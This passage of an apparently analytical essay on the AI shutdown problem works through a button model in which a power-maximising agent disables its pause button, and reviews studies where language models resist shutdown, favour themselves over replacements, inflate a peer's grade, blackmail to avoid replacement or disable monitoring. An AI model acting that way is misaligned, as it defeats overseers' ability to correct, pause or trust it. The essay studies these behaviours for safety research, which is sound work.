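With one human and ξ = η = 1, this is −1/X. The formula gives more weight to people who have little power. Cutting someone from two goals to one lowers the sum by 0.5, and no gain for another person who already has two goals can make up for that, because it would always add less than 0.5. Setting η above 1 makes the agent prefer power that stays even over time.

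**The agent's policy.** The agent adds up discounted rewards and applies the power-law rule:

V_r(s) = U_r(s) + Σ_a π_r(a | s) Q_r(s, a), with Q_r(s, a) = γ_r E[ V_r(s′) ]

π_r(a | s) ∝ (−Q_r(s, a))^(−β_r)

The expectation gives all the human's possible goals equal weight. The options in the example score −0.55, −1 and −2 when only the next state's reward counts. At β_r = 5, the agent labels the buttons 95% of the time.

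### How survival acquires value

Whether the agent is running affects its reward only through V^e, because she can reach some goals only with its help. Suppose she can reach 50 goals alone and 100 with the agent. The agent's reward is then −0.02 per period if it is shut down and −0.01 if it is running. At γ = 0.99, these add up to −2 and −1, so permanent shutdown lowers the agent's total reward by 1, doubling the penalty it would otherwise expect. If she could reach all 100 goals alone, this loss would disappear, as it did when a replacement took over from the warehouse agent.

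The same objective makes the agent cautious in several ways. In the 2025 paper, an agent that cares only about a human's present power asks her twice for confirmation before obeying if she makes mistakes 10% of the time and has a discount factor of 0.99. In the 2026 paper, it asks only once, because the calculation also discounts the first round of questions. The agent also avoids offering her too many options, since a softmax human with β_h = 3 does best with about 19. It withholds things she could harm herself with. In one example, it gives her a pill that causes a permanent coma only if the chance that she takes it in any period is below about one in a million. A destroy button is similar, because pressing it would also permanently reduce what she can do.

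### The button model

Heitzig and Potham consider one human and an agent with a pause button and a destroy button. The human can reach x goals without the agent and y with it, where y is larger. A working button adds one more goal, since she might want to pause or destroy the agent.

| State | Her power X |
|---|---|
| Active, both buttons disabled | y |
| Active, pause button works | y + 1 |
| Active, both buttons work | y + 2 |
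| Paused, pause button works | x + 1 |
| Paused, both buttons work | x + 2 |
| Destroyed | x |

In each period, the human pauses the agent with probability p and destroys it with probability q, if the button settings allow it. If she presses neither button, an active agent can change the settings. The agent cannot act while paused, and destruction is permanent.

The analysis assumes that β_r is infinite, so the agent always picks the best setting. The best setting does not change over time, which leaves three policies to compare: disable both buttons, enable only the pause button, or enable both.

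In the 2025 paper's example, with γ = 0.99, p = q = 0.01, y = 100 and a reward of −1/X, the agent disables both buttons only if x is at most about 1. It would enable both only if x were above 100, which the model rules out. If q falls to 0.001, it enables both when x is above about 92. In all other cases, it leaves only the pause button working. Heitzig and Potham conclude that the agent disables its pause button only if the human would have very little power without it.

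### Checking the thresholds

The lower threshold does not survive a check. Let A be the value of being active with only the pause button working, and B the value of being paused:

A = −1/(y + 1) + γ[ pB + (1 − p)A ]

B = −1/(x + 1) + γ[ pB + (1 − p)A ]

The brackets are identical, so B is lower than A by 1/(x + 1) − 1/(y + 1). Substituting this into the first line gives

(1 − γ)A = −(1 − γp)/(y + 1) − γp/(x + 1)

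which is also the solution in the 2026 proof. Disabling both buttons gives −1/y in every period. The two policies are equally good when

x + 1 = γp × y(y − x), so x = (γpy² − 1)/(1 + γpy)

With the published numbers, x = 98/1.99 = 49.2. Below that, the agent does better to disable both buttons.

The 2025 formula takes the smaller of two bounds. The first is this 49.2. The second compares disabling both buttons with enabling both, but its equation leaves out the chance that she destroys the agent while it is active, as if she could do so only after pausing it. This omission lowers the second bound to about 1. With the missing term restored, the second bound is about 98, so the formula gives 49.2.

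The other threshold holds up. Solving the equations with q = 0.001 gives 91.8, close to the published 92. The table shows the value of each policy at several points, with p = 0.01 throughout:

| x | q | Disable both | Pause button only | Enable both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | −1 | −1.070 | −5.504 |
| 50 | 0.01 | −1 | −0.9997 | −1.492 |
| 90 | 0.01 | −1 | −0.991 | −1.046 |
| 95 | 0.001 | −1 | −0.991 | −0.987 |

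The correction changes the conclusion. The agent disables its pause button whenever its help lets the human reach slightly more than twice as many goals, and a useful assistant could easily help that much.

At q = 0.01, the agent would disable the destroy button even if the agent's help were worth nothing. With x and y both at 100, the pause button alone gives −0.99010, slightly higher than the −0.99015 that both buttons give. This difference comes from how the model counts goals, not from the agent's usefulness. The ability to destroy the agent counts as one of the human's goals, but once she has used it, she can no longer pause or destroy anything.

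### What changed in 2026

According to Proposition 10 in Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper, the agent disables the destroy button for most parameter combinations, and it enables the pause button unless p, q or y − x is too large. This gives more prominence to cases where the agent refuses to be paused. The thresholds of 1 and 92 no longer appear. The proof instead solves the linear equations for all three policies and derives approximations from them.

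If the human uses both buttons very rarely, the agent leaves both working. If she is almost certain to pause the agent, it usually disables both. In a plot for x = 90 and y = 100, the agent keeps only the pause button if p is below about 1/11 and q is not negligible. This limit on p agrees with the value of 0.092 from the exact formula above.

The theory around the proposition has changed more. The main equations no longer include the human's cautious Q-values and instead take her behaviour for each goal as given. An appendix offers a boundedly rational human as one example. The paper also derives the power measure from axioms, one of which requires that discounting all her chances equally does not change which situation gives her more power. A new parameter represents aversion to uncertainty, and the button proof sets it to 1 so that a Bellman equation still holds. The general theory assumes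 that play never returns to an earlier state. The button model breaks this assumption by moving back and forth between active and paused, but this is not a problem here because each fixed policy still has exactly one set of values.

A more important problem is that the proof mixes up its units. The 2026 paper measures individual power in bits, and another of its axioms requires the bits of independent games to be added together. If a working pause button adds one bit, it doubles the number of goals she can reach. But the proof puts x and y into the reward formula as if they were numbers of goals, so the button adds just one goal.

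The agent's decision about its pause button can depend on whether x and y are bits or numbers of goals. If they are bits and the reward is still −1 divided by the number of goals, the agent keeps the button as long as its help multiplies the human's goals by less than 1 + 1/(γp), or 102 at p = 0.01. Moving from 90 to 100 bits multiplies them by 1,024, so the agent would disable the button. If x and y are numbers of goals, moving from 90 to 100 is an 11% increase, so the agent keeps the button.

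### How many goals, and how long a pause

Counting the pause button as one goal makes the result depend on how many other goals the analyst lists. When x and y are both large, the 2026 approximation says that the agent prefers a working pause button to disabling both if γp(y − x) is below 1. At p = 0.01, its help must add fewer than about 101 goals, whether she has a thousand others or a million. The exact formula gives the share of her y goals that she must be able to reach alone before the agent leaves the pause button working:

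| | p = 0.001 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 100 | 8% | 49% | 91% |
| y = 1,000 | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| y = 10,000 | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

An analyst who describes her goals in finer detail therefore gets an agent that is less willing to be paused. Thorstad objected to counting reward functions for a similar reason, because dividing the world into more states changed the answer.

One can defend the model by letting p depend on y. If she draws her goal at random and pausing is one of about y possibilities, she will want to pause the agent about once in y periods. The threshold then stays near half of y regardless of the number of goals, as the table shows for 100 goals at p = 0.01 and 1,000 goals at p = 0.001. But Heitzig and Potham treat p as a separate assumption, and operators don't usually decide when to pause a machine by choosing at random from everything they might want.

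The pauses in the model are also very short. In the equations for A and B, p is the chance that the agent is paused in the next period, whether or not it is paused now, so at p = 0.01, 99% of pauses end after a single period. If the human instead presses the button with probability 0.01 in each period, whether to pause the agent or restart it, a pause lasts 100 periods on average, and the agent disables the pause button unless x is above about 97. An operator who pauses a system to investigate a fault may need longer than one period, and longer pauses give the agent more reason to disable the button.

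The discount factor γ has little effect on the original threshold, because so little of the loss comes far in the future. At γ = 0.9, the threshold is 46.8 instead of 49.2.

### A fixed human and a perfect maximiser

The button model fixes the human's behaviour in advance, so p and q never change. She doesn't become more suspicious when she finds the destroy button disabled, and she can't decide against starting an agent that will disable it. Heitzig and Potham avoid strategic equilibrium partly because a game may have several equilibria, but their 2026 paper does allow the human to respond to what the agent has already done if the state records it.

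Her presses also don't depend on whether the agent is doing harm. Suppose instead that the agent has a 1% chance per period of developing a permanent fault that leaves her with only 10 goals, and that she destroys it exactly when this happens, which brings her back to 50. This example leaves out the pause button and the extra goal for the destroy button. With y = 100, the agent's value is −5.48 if it has disabled the destroy button and −1.50 if it hasn't, so the same objective now gives it an incentive to keep the button working.

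An appendix to the 2026 paper suggests adding a similar risk. The agent's model of the world would include a small chance that the agent becomes corrupted, after which the sign of its power measure reverses. The button analysis doesn't include this risk.

The infinite β_r is also a mismatch, because the proposed agent chooses softly. This difference matters because the values in the button model are so close together. At x = 90 and q = 0.01, applying the power law with β_r = 5 to the three values gives probabilities of 37% for enabling only the pause button, 35% for disabling both buttons and 28% for enabling both.

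Each choice matters even less if the agent can change the setting again next period. When its values account for this, it picks each setting about a third of the time. The human can then destroy it in about a third of the periods in which it is active, and does so after roughly 300 periods on average. β_r would have to be about 25,000 for the agent to enable only the pause button nine times as often as it disables both buttons.

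So an agent with β_r = 5 would not reliably protect itself from destruction, but it would also disable its pause button about a third of the time with little reason to. The published pattern describes a near-perfect maximiser, the kind of agent Heitzig and Potham chose a soft rule to avoid.

### The door experiment

The 2025 paper's only experiment tests a different task. In a small gridworld, a locked door separates the human from her goal, a green square. The agent isn't given her goal and treats every open cell as a possible one. It first learns how she would behave for each goal, then learns its own policy from the resulting power measure. Heitzig and Potham trained it five times with different random seeds, using ζ = 2, ξ = 1, η = 1.1, discount factors of 0.99 and a β_r that rose to 5 during training.

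In all five runs the agent fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This is good evidence that, in a small world, the objective can produce helpful behaviour without rewarding the agent for opening doors. Stepping aside is the strongest evidence, because an agent that valued only its own access would have no reason to do it.

The gridworld has no pause or destroy button, so the experiment doesn't test how the agent responds to shutdown. The theory suggests that its response would depend on timing. Before the door is open, shutting down the agent would leave the human locked in. Once the agent has opened the door and stepped aside, the human can reach every cell without it, so the agent would lose almost no value by being shut down. The 2026 paper reports no experiments and leaves empirical tests to a companion paper.

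### Are the refusals acceptable?

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their agent may refuse to be destroyed or even paused. They reply that it does so only when this increases total human power, so the refusals aren't clearly undesirable. This is plausible in some cases, such as when the agent runs a hospital's ventilators and a bored employee sometimes presses the pause button. Patients are then better off if the button doesn't work. Designers can also adjust the parameters, and Heitzig and Potham claim only that such an objective might be safer than rewarding an agent directly for particular outcomes.

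But the same defence would excuse behaviour few people would accept. Heitzig and Potham describe two people who each choose whether to cooperate. If they have correct beliefs about each other, one cooperates and the other doesn't, and their chances of reaching their goals are 1/3 and 1. If the agent makes each believe that the other will defect, both cooperate and each has a chance of 3/4. The agent's reward is higher in the second case, so it deceives them. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for such false beliefs, although the deception raises total power as they measure it. They could likewise add a penalty for disabling a pause button.

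A more serious objection is that x and y are the agent's own estimates. An agent that overestimates its help disables the buttons too readily, and nobody can then use them to correct it. Suppose she can reach 60 goals alone, but the agent estimates only 40. If its help does bring her to 100, disabling both buttons instead of leaving the pause button working lowers the value by only 0.003, as measured by the agent's own value function. But suppose the agent is also wrong about its help, and its interference leaves her with 50 goals. It then calculates a value of −1 when the true value is −2, and destroying it would have raised that to −1.67. Carey's agent with a wrong prior had the same weakness, since it was most confident where it most needed correction. Heitzig and Potham themselves warn that faulty training could produce convenient but inaccurate world models and "wishful thinking", and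 they call for independent attempts to break the approach.

People may also come to depend on the agent. Suppose the human can reach 60 goals alone at first, so the agent leaves the pause button working. As the agent takes over more of her work, she forgets how to do some of it, and x falls to 40. The agent then disables the button, although its objective hasn't changed. From then on its value is −1/(y(1 − γ)), which doesn't depend on x, so the agent gains nothing by keeping her able to manage without it.

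The 2026 appendix offers a partial remedy in which the agent assumes that it might break down. With a 1% chance per period of a permanent breakdown, raising x from 20 to 50 would improve the agent's value from −2.99 to −1.50, so it would have a reason to maintain her skills. It would still have to judge for itself how much she could do alone.

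## What the models can and cannot show about trained systems

Heitzig and Potham wrote down their agent's reward, so its response to the pause button follows from the equations. Nobody writes down what a language model values. Its developers train it on text, on example answers and on scores for its own answers, and then see how it behaves. If the model later resists shutdown, the button game offers a ready explanation, but that explanation combines three claims:

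- The situation contains an incentive: under some reward function, resisting is worth more than leaving shutdown possible.
- Training has produced a model whose behaviour responds to that incentive.
- The incentive caused the act of resistance that someone observed.

Solving a game can show only that an incentive exists. A trained system may not act on that incentive, just as a chess novice may miss a winning move. It may also resist shutdown when it has nothing to gain, for example because it misread an instruction.

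### What training would have to do

In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts a model so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. An agent trained this way on the button game itself may not learn to disable the button, even though doing so would earn more reward.

Training can reward the agent for disabling the button only if the agent does so during training. If it disables the button once in 10,000 attempts before training, a run of 1,000 attempts has less than a 10% chance of containing an example to reward.

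The agent also learns to disable the button only if later rewards count towards the decision. With the standard numbers, disabling the button loses the agent 2 immediately, which it recovers gradually. Ten periods are too few to recover the full amount, so the agent learns to leave the button alone if every training episode ends by then, and to disable it if episodes last eleven periods or more.

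For the game's results to apply to a trained system, the training reward must also resemble the reward in the game. Developers usually reward obedience as well as finished work, and a large enough penalty for disobeying removes the self-preservation incentive. Mao (2026) notes in *Existential Indifference* that networks trained on human feedback have no explicit utility function, so the analyst has to guess at one.

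Even an agent that disables the button in every training episode may not be responding to the incentive. It may have learned to compare what happens if it is shut down with what happens if it is not, or just to remove whatever interrupts its work, and both earn the same reward in training. The difference shows only in a new situation, such as one where an equally good replacement would finish the job. An agent that makes the comparison then has no reason to resist shutdown, but one that has only learned to remove interruptions resists anyway.

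### Interruptions during learning

In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied whether interrupting an agent while it learns teaches it to avoid interruptions. They called an agent safely interruptible if it still learns the policy that would be best without them. Two standard algorithms differ in this respect. Both estimate Q-values by moving the old estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

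SARSA: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that actually follows

Suppose a robot can deliver a crate through a supervised corridor for a reward of 10, or by a longer route for 7. A supervisor turns it back in the corridor 40% of the time, and it then earns nothing. SARSA includes the forced actions in its estimate, so it values the corridor at 6 and learns to take the longer route. Q-learning bases its estimate on the best action available in the corridor, whether or not the supervisor allowed it, so it values the corridor at 10 and keeps using it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible if it explores enough, and that SARSA needs a small change to be safely interruptible.

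This works because the supervisor overrides an action. In the button game, a press instead moves the agent to the off state, which the agent learns through Q-learning is worth 0. The agent therefore learns the usual values, 8 for disabling the button and 7.48 for waiting, and disables it. The developer could prevent this by discarding every step in which someone presses the button. The agent would then learn as if nobody ever pressed it, and value waiting at 10.

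Reinforcement learning for language models usually scores attempts the model produced, which makes it more like SARSA. If interrupted attempts score zero, training favours behaviour that avoids interruptions. Whether a developer counts or excludes those attempts could therefore affect how the model later responds to shutdown.

### Rewards that treat means as ends

Many developers learn the reward function from people's choices between examples of behaviour. People often choose something because of what it leads to, so the learned function can reward a means as if it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how harmful this can be in a game with three states. An agent starts in an ordinary state with reward 0. From there it occasionally reaches a stepping stone with reward −1. It can stay on the stepping stone, or move on to a goal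 with a large reward and then return to the start.

Suppose the goal is worth 20 and the agent needs 100 periods on average to reach the stepping stone. Going on to the goal earns 19 every 102 periods, or about 0.19 per period. Now suppose the learned reward for the stepping stone is 1 instead of −1, because people like to see the agent get there. Staying then earns 1 per period and going on earns only 0.21, so the agent stays. Its true reward is −1 per period, the lowest possible.

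Marklund and colleagues prove that a common method of reward learning produces this error when people compare single steps and take future rewards into account. The learned reward then equals the value of each state plus a constant. They expect real cases to be less clear-cut, but still think anticipated rewards will heavily influence what the method learns.

Being switched on is also a means to an end, because an agent has to be running to finish its work. People who compare recordings of an agent may therefore prefer those in which it is still running. A reward learned from these comparisons could include a bonus for running that nobody intended. Like the bonus in the warehouse example, it could make the agent resist shutdown even when an equally good replacement would take over.

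An observer may be unable to detect such a bonus, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. Similarly, an agent that always disables the button may do so because it values its work or because it values running for its own sake.

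### Token scores are not Q-values

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a score for every possible next token, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The softmax rule for agents applies the same formula to Q-values. A language model's initial training sets its scores to predict text, so a high score means that a token is likely to come next, not necessarily that it leads to high reward. Users can make the output more or less random by dividing the scores by a temperature. This acts on the formula as β does, but it only sharpens or flattens the text predictions.

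Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, measured such scores directly. Davaripour gave a small language model invented shutdown scenarios with two lettered answers, one accepting shutdown and the other keeping the process running. Each scenario was presented with the answers in both orders, because models can favour a particular letter whatever it stands for. Adjusting the model's internal activity switched its answer to accepting shutdown in four validation and test scenarios, but each time in only one of the two orders, whereas a difference in Q-values would not depend on the order. Davaripour also warns that a preference for continuing in this test doesn't show a motive.

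An act of resistance usually takes many tokens, and a model can express it in many ways. The probability that the model resists is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that amount to resisting, so an analyst can't calculate it from a single pair of token scores.

### The optimum under a penalty for leaving a reference model

One form of training connects a model's probabilities to rewards. The developer trains a new model from a reference model, rewarding good responses but subtracting a penalty that grows as the new model's probabilities move away from the reference model's.

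For a single prompt, let R(a) be the reward for a complete response a, ρ(a) its probability under the reference model, and π(a) its probability under the new model. With a penalty weight τ, training tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ_a π(a) R(a) − τ Σ_a π(a) log(π(a)/ρ(a))

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π is from ρ. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal. To find the best π, define

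π*(a) = ρ(a) exp(R(a)/τ) / Z, where Z = Σ_b ρ(b) exp(R(b)/τ)

Taking logarithms gives R(a) = τ log(π*(a)/ρ(a)) + τ log Z. Substituting this into J cancels the ρ terms and leaves

J(π) = τ log Z − τ Σ_a π(a) log(π(a)/π*(a))

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the remaining sum is the divergence of π from π*, so J is highest when π = π*. This is soft Q-learning for a single step, with β = 1/τ.

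If every resisting response earns the same reward, and every compliant response earns another, training multiplies the reference model's odds of resisting by exp(gap/τ), where the gap is the difference between these rewards. With a gap of 0.52, the one-step incentive in the button game, the new model resists with these probabilities:

| Reference model resists | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of the time | 0.17% | 15% |
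| 10% of the time | 16% | 95% |

The incentive is the same in all four cases, so a rate of resistance alone is weak evidence about it. The change in log-odds from the reference model to the trained model is more informative because it equals gap/τ at the optimum. At τ = 0.1, this change is 5.2 in both rows.

The formula applies only if training reaches the optimum, uses this penalty, and includes prompts like the one in question. Real training often stops early or adds other objectives. If training never included a decision about shutdown, we can't use the formula to predict what the model will do when it faces one. R must be the reward the developer used in training, which may differ from the points or goals in a later test. For tasks with several steps, the Q-values of soft Q-learning replace R, and the reference probabilities stay in the formula.

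### What the games predict

An analyst who doesn't know a model's reward function can still predict how its behaviour should change with the situation if it responds to the incentive. The model should resist shutdown more when it has more reward left to gain, when shutdown is more likely, and when the penalty for resisting is smaller. In the button game, an agent that chooses its current action by the softmax rule and acts optimally afterwards disables the button 63% of the time at β = 1. This rises to 81% if the reward for running doubles, 78% if the press probability doubles, and 67% if the penalty for disabling the button halves.

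The agent should also resist less if its shutdown is temporary, if a replacement will do the work, or if an attempt to resist is likely to fail. These predictions are about differences between situations, so a high rate of resistance in a single situation doesn't test them.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies AI risks, gave thirteen leading language models a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that continuing would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

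Clearer instructions greatly reduced these rates. When the user's message told the models to comply with shutdown, GPT-5 resisted in 0% of runs, o3 in 2% and Grok 4 in 72%. When the message added that they should comply even if this interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. Its rate fell to 2% when the message gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, reports a rate of about 90% for Grok 4 under a strict instruction, perhaps for a different version of the prompt. Mao gives a total of more than 100,000 trials, so these rates are unlikely to come from a few unusual runs.

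Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, examined the same test in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. They report that Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting shutdown when the instructions clearly gave it priority. The models also always complied when told to shut down after finishing the problems. This fits the games, because an agent with no work left has nothing to gain by staying on. If the models had a general drive to survive, we would expect them to resist in that case too.

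*Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that resistance also disappeared when the team told models that a more capable system would replace them. An agent that cares only about the work would respond the same way.

However, Chin reports that Palisade's models resisted more when they learned that they would never run again. An agent that expects to earn rewards in later runs should do this, while one that cares only about the current maths problems should not, since it loses the same problems either way. But "never run again" also sounds more like a story about an AI fighting for its life, so the models may have been imitating such stories.

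None of these comparisons varies how many problems remain, how likely the shutdown is or how much a model loses by resisting. The experiment therefore shows that some models resist in this setting, but it tests the games' main predictions only weakly. Chin mentions that Palisade later also found some resistance in a physical robot, and that instructions reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

### Deciding on one's own replacement

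In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to decide whether a company should upgrade its AI system. Each model was given 1,000 scenarios twice, once as the deployed system and once as the proposed replacement. Both versions of a scenario contained the same figures, and the replacement's average test scores were up to five percentage points higher.

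A model might reasonably reject a small improvement because switching takes effort, but it should then reject it in both roles. Migliarini and colleagues counted how often a model kept the old system when it was the old system and chose the new one when it was the new one. This happened in 3.5% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. The rate was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models. A model that answered at random would favor itself in both roles 25% of the time, but it would favor the other system in both roles just as often, and the models did that extremely rarely.

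The models favoured their own role most when the replacement was less than two points better. An agent that values good test scores and also receives a bonus for being the system in use would be likely to do this, because it would give up the bonus only for a large enough improvement. But a model that thinks its job is to argue for whichever system it represents would also do this, because a weak case is easier to argue when the figures are close.

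Other variations don't settle which explanation is right. For one version of Qwen3-30B, calling the replacement a fine-tuned version of the old system lowered the rate from 76.6% to 67.9%, and telling the model to accept replacement lowered it to 32.1%. Longer reasoning reduced the rate in the three models where Migliarini and colleagues tested it, either because the models compared the figures more carefully or because they recognised the test. In a reasoning version of the same Qwen model, adding "This is an evaluation" lowered the rate from about 33% to 20%.

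A low rate doesn't always show good judgement either. In a test with real products, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly any rival, including some with weaker published results. Migliarini and colleagues caution that their measure captures choices under constraint, not the motives behind them.

### Protecting another model

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026), the system facing shutdown is another AI. A model has to assess a peer's work or manage the files the peer is stored in, and if it does the job faithfully, the peer will be shut down or deleted. The model has a record of its past dealings with the peer but no instruction to protect it.

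All eight models, from six developers, sometimes interfered with a peer's shutdown, for example by inflating the peer's grade. They did so more often when the peer was cooperative. In *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, Kahn (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash interfered with the shutdown of a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly instead. Gemini 3 Pro also resisted its own shutdown more often when it had a peer, 31% of the time compared with 1% without one.

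The button game doesn't explain this, because the model loses nothing when its peer is switched off. An analyst could add a reward for the peer's survival, but could fit almost any result that way. It is more useful to test whether the effect depends on the peer being an AI. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, did this in four of them by replacing the peer with a human employee who would lose their job. The models protected humans and AIs to a similar extent, which suggests that concern for a colleague, or a tendency to avoid harming anyone, explains more of the effect than loyalty among machines does.

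The replication found the same direction of effect in most scenarios, but rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. More reasoning effort increased interference in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. The replication also followed one small model, OLMo-3-7B, through its later training. The sum of its rates for four kinds of interference barely changed, at 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 percentage points, although some kinds became rarer and others more common. So the later training neither created nor removed the tendency in this model.

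### Were the instructions unclear?

In the maths test, the models had one instruction to solve the problems and another that implied they should stop. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that Gemini often treated the shutdown notice as part of a puzzle. Clearer wording removed the resistance, which is strong evidence that confusion about priorities was a major cause of it.

A model's compliance with a clear order doesn't show that the self-preservation incentive played no part. As commenters on the DeepMind write-up objected, the order may work like a higher penalty for disabling the button, giving the model a stronger reason to comply while it still gains as much from running. A co-author of the write-up replied that the model may want to stay on only to finish the task in its instructions, which is little evidence of a goal that lasts across tasks. A critic answered that a model that worked out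 the value of staying on anew in each task could be just as dangerous.

Unclear instructions are a poor explanation of peer protection. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* used another language model to classify Kimi K2.5's written reasoning. In 99% of the cases where Kimi K2.5 moved a peer's files against instructions, its reasoning included both an acknowledgement of the conflict and a justification.

### Is it a habit of finishing tasks?

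Chin reports Palisade's suggestion that training on maths and programming teaches models to work around obstacles, because it rewards them for reaching the right answer. A model with this habit would resist anything that blocked its task, without comparing future rewards.

Experiments that vary how strongly the prompt stresses a goal give some support for this. Chin describes a 2024 evaluation by Apollo Research in which OpenAI's o1 tried to disable the system monitoring it in about 5% of tests when it had a strongly worded goal, and in under 1% without one. Kahn reports a Google DeepMind finding from March 2026 that earlier demonstrations of resistance depended largely on prompts of this kind. *SchemeArena* (2026) varied goals and pressure separately and also found that an explicit long-term goal was the main driver of deceptive behaviour. But an agent that compares values would also resist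 more if it cared more about its goal, so these results don't distinguish a habit from a response to the incentive.

The habit of finishing tasks doesn't explain peer protection. Completing the assigned task there means letting the peer's shutdown go ahead, so the habit should make the model less likely to interfere.

### Is it imitation?

Language models learn from text that includes stories in which an AI resists being shut down. After a 2025 study in which models threatened to reveal an executive's affair to avoid being replaced, Anthropic, which develops Claude, investigated whether such stories could have contributed to this behaviour. Most models still made the threat when their replacement had the same goals and they had no explicit goal of their own. An agent that cared only about the work and believed what it read about its replacement would have had little reason to make the threat.

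Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three possible causes of the misbehaviour: training on good behaviour had rewarded the wrong thing, other training had generalised badly, or safety training had left a gap in which Claude fell back on what it had learned from text. They favour the third explanation. Claude's safety training had consisted mainly of conversations and had hardly covered tasks that involve using software tools. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude, as if it were playing a different character. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account, adds that a scaled-down run of the later training on a smaller model lowered the rate of misbehaviour only slightly, which suggests that this training had not created the problem.

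Kutasov and colleagues then trained models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The formula above would give the same drop if the new texts cut the reference model's odds of misbehaving to about an eighth and left every reward unchanged.

This is the best available evidence for imitation, because the researchers changed the model's training data and its behaviour changed too. It doesn't prove that science fiction caused the original behaviour, since stories about good conduct could also weaken a tendency that came from somewhere else. The result concerns Claude models in invented ethical dilemmas, so it may not apply to Grok 4 solving maths problems.

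A lower rate on one test may also reflect a narrow fix. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model directly on similar dilemmas, it improved on the test but not on a broader assessment. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud in other test scenarios.

### An experiment to tell the explanations apart

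A better test would vary the incentive. Suppose a model works in an isolated environment on small tasks worth one point each. With n tasks left, it receives a notice that it will be shut down with probability p. It can accept this or give up c points to cancel the shutdown. The experimenter provides cancelling as an ordinary option, so the model never has to defeat a safeguard. Its incentive to cancel is pn − c.

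The expected loss from shutdown is two points with 20 tasks left and a 10% risk, and also with four tasks left and a 50% risk. If the model responds to this incentive, it should cancel equally often in both cases when cancelling takes away the same number of points. A model that reacts only to the number of tasks left, or only to a high probability of shutdown, will cancel more often in one case than in the other.

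The experimenter would then change one other feature at a time. The explanations predict different effects on how often the model cancels:

| Change | Response to incentive | Unclear instructions | Habit of finishing tasks | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More points at stake | More | No change | No change | No change |
| Higher price for cancelling | Less | No change | No change | No change |
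| Equally good replacement finishes the tasks | Stops | No change | No change | Little change |
| Shutdown given clear priority | Less, if it values obedience | Stops | Less, if it also learned to obey | Depends on the story |
| No tasks left | Stops | Stops | Stops | May continue |
| A fault in another program threatens the tasks instead | No change | No change | No change | Less |
| Dramatic wording or a different name for the AI | No change | No change | No change | Changes |

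These are predictions for pure cases, and a real model may combine several. To estimate how much the incentive contributes, the experimenter could fit

log-odds of cancelling = a + b(pn − c)

separately for each wording. If the model cancels 27% of the time when the incentive is −1 and 73% when it is 1, b is about 1. If dramatic wording raises a while b stays near zero, the wording matters and the incentive doesn't.

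A positive b would show that the model responds to the incentive in the prompt, but perhaps only because it was instructed to collect points. To find out whether training can create such a response, the experimenter could train three copies of a small model on unrelated tasks. Two of the copies sometimes face interruptions that they can avoid by giving up some reward. One of these two receives zero reward for every interrupted attempt. For the other, the experimenter discards interrupted attempts and compares only the rest. The third copy never faces interruptions. All three then take the shutdown test. If the copy that received zeros has a higher b than the others, training taught it to respond to the incentive. If it has a higher a but the same b, it learned a habit of avoiding interruptions.

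The experiment needs nearly 700 runs in each condition to distinguish a cancellation rate of 10% from one of 15% by the usual statistical standards. Even 300 runs without a cancellation are compatible with a true rate of 1%. Models may also recognise the test and behave differently in real use, so the experimenter should vary how realistic the test looks and check whether b changes.

Even a successful experiment would not show what caused a particular act. Suppose a model cancels in 90% of runs when the work would otherwise go unfinished, and in 70% when a replacement would finish it. If the incentive never makes cancelling less likely, it made the difference in 20 of every 90 runs in which the model cancelled. In the other 70, the model would have cancelled anyway, and we can't tell from the rates which runs belong to which group.
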